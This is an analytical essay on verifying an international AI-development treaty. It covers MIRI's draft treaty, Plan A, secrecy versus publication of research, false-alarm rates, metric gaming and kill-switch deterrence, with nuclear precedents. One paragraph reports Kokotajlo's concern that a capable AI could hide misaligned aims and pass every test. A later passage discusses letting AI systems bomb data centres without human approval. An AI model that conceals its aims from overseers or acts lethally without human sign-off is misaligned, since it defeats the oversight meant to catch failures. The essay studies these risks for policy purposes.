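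*Article IX*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the treaty's own agency conduct the interviews and doesn't mention oversight by the home government. It would monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. This could reveal that a group of experts had moved to the same remote town, but it would put thousands of people who have done nothing wrong under permanent surveillance.

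Unlike the other checks, the check on training runs examines the product of research. MIRI's draft allows monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but only with approved methods. If a run used a new method, inspectors would have physical evidence that somebody had done restricted research, even if they did not know who had done it or where.

Article X protects whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, offers them asylum and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. It also lets a country ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host has to admit inspectors within 24 hours and can face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the treaty's executive council has to approve each one by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as a model,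 an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

MIRI expects intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects but acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape detection. A group that small could start a new approach to AI.

### The argument over publication

The basic objection to openness is that covert projects can also read published research. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* adds that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous. Anyone can download the parameters of these models, and inspectors could not recall the copies.

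*AI 2040 transparency plan* accepts that algorithms will leak, but argues that secrecy would prevent less of this than people expect. Researchers can memorise an algorithm and tell their government about it after work, so moving the research to guarded sites lowers the estimated leak only from 67% to 47%. Reducing it to 14% would require shutting researchers and auditors in together, and outsiders could not then oversee them properly.

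But even the smaller reduction would help. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the covert project would wait about five years at a ratio of 400 with a 67% leak, seven years with a 47% leak and 24 years with a 14% leak. With a 67% leak, the wait would reach ten years only if governments held algorithmic improvement to about 2.4-fold a year.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, the critic who favours secrecy would make it a serious crime to spread advanced AI research. Only researchers with a security clearance would learn of it, and Chinese and American officials would be constantly present in each other's labs. Another participant replied that if the labs found a very efficient algorithm, both governments would know it, and each could secretly use it to build superintelligence. The critic still thought this better than letting everyone have it, but put the chance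 of human extinction within three years at 95% even then. The critic wants secrecy in order to delay the discovery.

The reply shows that this kind of secrecy offers no protection from the governments best able to hide chips. It isn't by itself a reason to publish, because publication would give the algorithm to the same two governments and to everyone else.

Kokotajlo mainly worries that restricting publication would make the public worse at judging AI's risks. If research stayed secret, the experts with the latest information would mostly work for the companies that officials were trying to regulate. The critic answered that more data won't persuade anyone who still doubts the danger after 20 years of rapid progress. The critic would also stop companies from building new models, which would leave no new safety claims for the public to assess. That is true while a halt lasts, but people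 would still need to judge when to end it. MIRI suggests waiting until safety researchers have a record of solved problems, which outsiders would need to be able to check.

Kokotajlo also has the usual objections to restricting speech. MIRI's ban would cover teaching and publishing, so a university lecture could violate it. But Kokotajlo said he was open to a stricter approach if it had enough political support and governments could reduce its disadvantages. The AI Futures Project also regards "Plan S", which would shut down advanced AI development, as a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A.

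Another argument for starting with secrecy, made by a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, is that a government can always publish secret research later, but nobody can withdraw research once it is published. Supporters of secrecy and openness disagree mostly about whether covert projects or bad regulation is the greater danger. Those who prefer openness worry more about bad regulation, and they want outsiders to catch regulators' mistakes early.

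### Ideas that look harmless at first

Openness and prohibition both depend on someone recognising a dangerous idea in time. An idea doesn't need a building or a power supply, and one person can remember it and carry it across a border. Even the people who think of it may not realise how important it is. In 2017, for example, Google's researchers presented the transformer mainly as a better method for machine translation.

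Under Plan A, regulators would often learn of a dangerous method at the same time as everyone else. In the scenario's dispute over continual learning, Chinese regulators think a Chinese company's early results are safe, but American regulators want to ban the work. The two presidents argue and eventually agree to a ban, but the results have been public the whole time.

MIRI's draft would have researchers report accidental discoveries privately. This works only if the discoverer recognises the danger and is willing to report it. An official reviewing the transformer in early 2017 would have had to recognise its importance from small experiments. A 30-second run on one H100 could have shown the transformer's advantage, and such a run uses about 1/300,000 of the computing that the draft allows without approval.

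Physicists faced the same problem with nuclear fission. In January 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the experiment that revealed it, and laboratories in several countries soon repeated their work. Some physicists tried that spring to organise a voluntary halt to publication, but a French group kept publishing. American and British journals later stopped printing the most sensitive work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing and concluded that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

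### Earlier controls on research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

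The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb in 1949 despite American secrecy, with help from spies in the American project. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but this is probably more because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make than because of secrecy. The nuclear comparison gives some support to controls on AI research as long as dangerous AI also needs something scarce, such as large numbers of chips.

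Controls on cryptography could rely less on physical scarcity. Until 1996 the United States regulated encryption exports as it did weapons exports. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can also forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions, and MIRI counts hundreds of such orders on cryptography patents. But mathematicians elsewhere could make the same discoveries. In the early 1970s British intelligence secretly discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. American academics discovered it independently and published it in 1976 and 1977. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released free encryption software, which soon spread abroad despite the export rules. An AI algorithm that ran on modest hardware would be at least as hard to contain.

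Researchers have also accepted limits voluntarily. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines that ruled out some of the riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so they would have less reason to sell their knowledge. MIRI suggests similar incentives for AI researchers who lose their jobs under a ban. Paying the leading companies' 5,000 technical staff $1 million each a year to do something else would cost $5 billion a year, about half a percent of the almost $1 trillion the world is spending on data centres.

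## From a measurement to a finding of violation

A power meter, a replayed computation or a chip count can show that a site doesn't match its declaration. Before anyone can say a state has broken an agreement, somebody has to rule out innocent explanations and decide what the agreement forbids. A government then has to be willing to act on the finding.

### From alarm to sanction

Suppose the power meters at a monitored data centre indicate that its chips did 8% more computing in March than the declared work required, and the agreement allows 5%. Secret training could explain the reading, but so could a cooling fault or a software update that made each operation use more energy.

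Nuclear inspectors deal with similar gaps. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that they check a state's accounts of its material, examine each plant's layout and keep the plant under surveillance. If the figures don't match, the operator has to explain why.

At the data centre, the operator blames the software update for the discrepancy. Inspectors can test this by running the same job on the old and new software. If the update accounts for only one of the eight percentage points, they might ask for a challenge inspection.

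Explanations about purpose are harder to test. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. The Soviet government said this one would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The radar's location was undisputed, but the argument over its purpose lasted until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it violated the treaty.

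A state may also refuse to let inspectors in. In a discussion of *an international ai slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, one participant suggests punishing states that refuse and keeping close enough track of chips that no secret site could have many. Another replies that inspectors won't see a classified site in the first place, and that security agencies will resist opening it.

Sanctions can take years to impose, even when the evidence is clear. Inspectors first saw Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in February 2003. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, almost four years after the visit. A covert project might have to wait only 3.3 years if algorithms improve sixfold a year.

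### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a test catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites. If 5% of sites cheat, then out of 1,000 sites the test flags 45 of the 50 cheats and about 9.5 of the 950 others. It is right in 45 of 54.5 alarms, or 83%. In general, if *b* is the share of sites that cheat, *s* the share of cheats the test catches and *f* the share of compliant sites it flags, the chance that an alarm is right is

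*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

| Share of sites that cheat | Correct alarms per 1,000 sites | False alarms per 1,000 sites | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 8 | 96% |
| 5% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

When an agreement works well, few sites cheat, so a larger share of alarms are false. If inspectors tested 1,000 honest sites every month with a 1% false alarm rate, they would get about 120 false alarms a year. MIRI's draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspectors would need a way to clear most alarms without one.

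A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. If 1% of sites cheat and both tests are of this quality, about 99% of the sites that set off both are cheating. But a software update might confuse both tests. If half of each test's false alarms had causes that set off both, the figure would fall to about 62%.

How sure a government needs to be depends on what it intends to do. If acting against an innocent site does harm *F*, and failing to act against a guilty one does harm *M*, acting is worthwhile once the probability of guilt exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). An inspection that does a hundredth as much harm as a missed violation is worthwhile at a probability of about 1%. A response that does twice as much harm as a missed violation requires a probability of about 67%. An alarm that is right 48% of the time therefore easily justifies an inspection but doesn't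 justify destroying a data centre.

### When the measure becomes the target

These error rates also assume that the site isn't adapting to the test. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments use them for control. The usual short form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Chipmakers have already adapted to export rules in this way. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 GB per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did as much arithmetic as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 GB per second. A treaty that counted H100e by arithmetic alone would instead encourage chips with slow arithmetic and excellent memory. Nvidia's H20 is close to such a chip. Its memory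 is faster than the H100's, so it runs large models much better than one would expect from its H100e count.

If inspectors register robots by their main controllers, manufacturers could build one controller that runs twenty arms. The number of registered robots would fall even though the arms did the same work.

A treaty might limit the share of research tasks that AI "leads", as Anthropic's index defines the term. A lab could have an employee approve each step of a task that the AI would otherwise finish alone. Graders would then rate the task one level lower, even if the employee approved everything without reading it.

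The parties could revise a measure whenever companies found a way around it. But each revision would favour one side, so they would have to bargain over it as they would over the original limit.

### Questions that measurements leave open

Inspectors can use replay to confirm that a data centre ran an approved model, but not that officials were right to approve it. A model may become more dangerous when a customer connects it to laboratory equipment, or when someone finds a better way to prompt it. Inspectors would see the same parameters and amount of computing as before.

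They also can't measure whether a model is *aligned*, meaning it pursues the aims its developers intended. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo says that a capable AI might realise its aims differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needed to. Developers could pass every test and still learn of the failure too late. He thinks this makes AI unlike nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to go off by accident and harm their owners.

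A government's intentions are also hard to infer. The extra computing in March might be a deliberate test of what inspectors will notice, or the work of one company that the government knows nothing about. The first calls for pressure on the government and the second for its help. Inspectors can learn something from how the government responds to their questions, but a cheating government also has good reason to appear helpful.

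### Agreed rules or bargaining power

Inspectors also cannot settle what ought to be forbidden. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing and how they could destroy it, but gives almost no procedure for deciding which uses to prohibit. In the scenario's dispute over continual learning, the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until one gives way. The scenario expects bans on practices that most countries consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

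According to the critique, transparency would then mainly help each side use its power with better information. Agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight over, and governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how disputes would be settled. The critic doubts that the gap is an accident, because a tie-breaking rule that suits Washington would probably not suit Beijing.

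One of the plan's authors replied that even case-by-case bargaining, backed by transparency, would be better than the present situation, and invited the critic to propose something better. Kokotajlo's interview suggests why Plan A leaves so much open. He compares it to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when staff on both sides were in constant contact though neither fully trusted the other. He imagines hundreds of officials from each government planning together, instead of signing a treaty and going home. But the wartime allies had a common enemy whose actions both could see, whereas Washington and Beijing may disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous.

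The critic's own model of a good procedure is the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. It has decided many cases against powerful countries, but one of them, the United States, also disabled its appeals court by blocking appointments. The court has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

Fixed rules can still settle some questions, such as disputes about the size of a training run. *Article IV* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a country that discovers a training run above the agreed limit to halt it and report it to the treaty's agency. The run can resume only with the agency's approval. Two-thirds of an executive council can authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology, which in a council of two would require both members. Article IV would not settle whether a small run used a dangerous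 method.

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), had a procedure for settling disputes over inspections. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access to a suspicious site within 14 days, an eight-member commission had seven days to decide, and Iran had three more to comply. Five votes were enough, and the United States, its European partners and the European Union together had five. Iran accepted this while sanctions were severely damaging its economy. China would be much less likely to accept a body in which it could be outvoted.

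The critic seems right that Plan A would be harder to sign without this procedure. Before a crisis, governments could at least agree on deadlines and on whether a disputed method may stay in use until the dispute is settled. The second choice is difficult because if the method must stop, either side can block the other's research by complaining, and if it may continue, either side can keep using a dangerous method by refusing to settle.

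### The people who receive the evidence

Another critic of Plan A thinks its weakest point is the conduct of the people who interpret the evidence. They have to decide whether a gap in the chip accounts is a clerical error, or whether a company's argument that its model is safe is sound. In the hypothetical failures that Plan A describes, the monitoring works but regulators defer to companies, officials approve arguments they want to believe, and a leader decides to race ahead. The threat of losing its chips may deter a state from cheating deliberately, but it doesn't stop an official from interpreting ambiguous evidence in the most convenient way.

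A case from 1979 supports this. On 22 September an American satellite built to detect nuclear tests recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa, typical of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Many intelligence analysts thought it was a test, and suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa. A White House panel concluded that it probably was not a test. The panel had technical reasons, but a confirmed test would also have been very awkward for President Jimmy Carter, who had made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons a priority.

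The critic proposes a code of conduct that officials would adopt before any crisis, with commitments such as telling the truth when it hurts them and repairing the harm they cause. The code would probably do little alone, since an official willing to distort a finding would also be willing to sign it. Rules that reduce the opportunity to distort findings seem more promising. An agreement could require inspectors to publish their readings before governments comment on them, and bar anyone who approved a model from judging a later complaint about it.

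Plan A relies on publicity for a similar purpose. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic who once worked for the British government, says that research transparency would make public all the evidence behind a ban on a training method, so anyone could check the regulators' work. Krier doubts that China's government would let the public see what its regulators do and why. Even where publicity is possible, it can expose a bad decision without reversing it.

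Krier also objects that the verification system could detect a state that abandons the plan but would not stop officials from misusing the system, for example by spying through network taps. The authors reply that the American government can already see inside data centres if it wants to, and that taps would also let the public and foreign governments see the code that trains AI. This is a reasonable defence of taps at research centres but a weaker one of taps on customers' conversations, because a state could keep the taps while dropping the privacy rules, and the other state might have no reason to object.

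### The power to halt a rival's chips

When persuasion fails, Plan A relies on a threat to the violator's data centres. Under the arrangement described in Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and their chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada and need messages from the United States. If either government caught the other breaking the agreement, it would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten notes that the technology may not be ready in time, in which case the two sides would start with cruder kill switches.

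According to 80,000 Hours, the foreign sites would let each side destroy the other's computers "bloodlessly" instead of starting a world war by bombing the other's territory. One reader quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China chose Canada because the United States could easily attack them there.

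Destroying the new data centres is supposed to return both countries roughly to where they were before the deal, so that a renewed race would be no faster. The threat of losing those chips gives a state less reason to cheat, but only if its rival notices in time, is able to destroy them and is willing to do so. If the chances of these three conditions are 90%, 80% and 50%, the threat works 36% of the time, barely above the one-third needed to deter cheating in the payoff example at the start. If the chance that the rival is willing falls to 30%, the threat works only 22% of the time, and better sensors can't raise that above one-third.

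Even noticing a problem in time is difficult. *Verification for International AI Governance* expects that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, but rates detecting AI emergencies as only a "maybe" after the same effort. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, made a related objection to an earlier proposal in which states would deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects.

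Davidson worries most about whether a country would be willing to punish a violation. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race. Fear of retaliation, which keeps each side from striking first in nuclear deterrence, would here discourage China from punishing the United States. Destroying data centres alone would also not be enough, because the United States could rebuild them quickly. China would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, which by then would make up most of the economy.

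The distribution of compute makes the threat even less credible. The United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, by Davidson's reading. Each would also keep some chips in "cold storage", safe from destruction, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If everything else were destroyed, America's advantage would grow from less than two to one to ten to one. China would therefore be reluctant to carry out the threat, while the United States might be tempted to use it as an excuse to restore its lead.

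The critic who asks whether Plan A is really a deal instead fears a *coercive halt* by China. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, Beijing could stop everyone's computing and gain from the damage. The two arguments differ on which country might do this because one is based on a comparison of chips and the other on a comparison of economies. In both, a government could use the halt for reasons unrelated to AI safety, and its rival would have to consider that before signing.

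False halts are a separate risk. A chip that needs "continue" messages stops if somebody cuts a cable or attacks the computers that send them. If a chip instead runs until it receives a "stop" message, a cheat can keep it running by blocking the message. If each side had a 1% chance per year of halting the other by mistake, the chance of at least one false halt in ten years would be 18%. At 5% a year, it would be 64%.

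Davidson suggests making the threat more credible by letting very reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval after a violation. A false alarm in September 1983 is a reason for caution. A Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. An automatic response would also require the treaty to define violations precisely enough for a machine to identify them, and the dispute over continual learning shows how hard that would be.

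Making a temporary halt a separate option from destroying the chips would reduce some of these risks. A two-day pause would do far less harm than destruction, so a government could order one on weaker evidence and send inspectors while the machines were idle. This would work only if the cheating state had not already disabled the switch, and a state could still order repeated pauses to slow a rival. The treaty could limit the number of pauses and require compensation for mistaken ones.

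### Iran and New START

Agreements can also end when nobody has found a violation. Friedman expects relative power to be the main obstacle to Plan A. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would make the deal attractive to Beijing, and he thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Similar objections could arise once a treaty is in force, especially when a new government takes office.

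The JCPOA limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, far below weapons grade. The inspectors' measurements were precise enough to reveal small breaches. In November 2016 they found that Iran had 130.1 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use, 0.1 tonnes over the limit. Iran then shipped 11 tonnes abroad.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. He objected that its limits expired, that it did not restrict missiles and that its inspection rules were too weak. The IAEA's director general confirmed the next day that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, and in July 2019 inspectors verified that its stockpile of enriched uranium had exceeded the 300 kg limit. They could still measure the stockpile while the deal was collapsing. Iran began to restrict their access in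 February 2021 and removed many of their cameras in 2022.

The JCPOA also had an unusual enforcement rule: if a participant in the deal complained of serious non-compliance, earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant that no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, but Iran did not go back to the deal's nuclear limits.

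Inspectors made 328 visits under New START before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Both countries said they would still observe the treaty's limits.

Inspectors could no longer use the counting method, although the method itself had not failed. The US State Department reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within New START's warhead limit throughout 2022. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.
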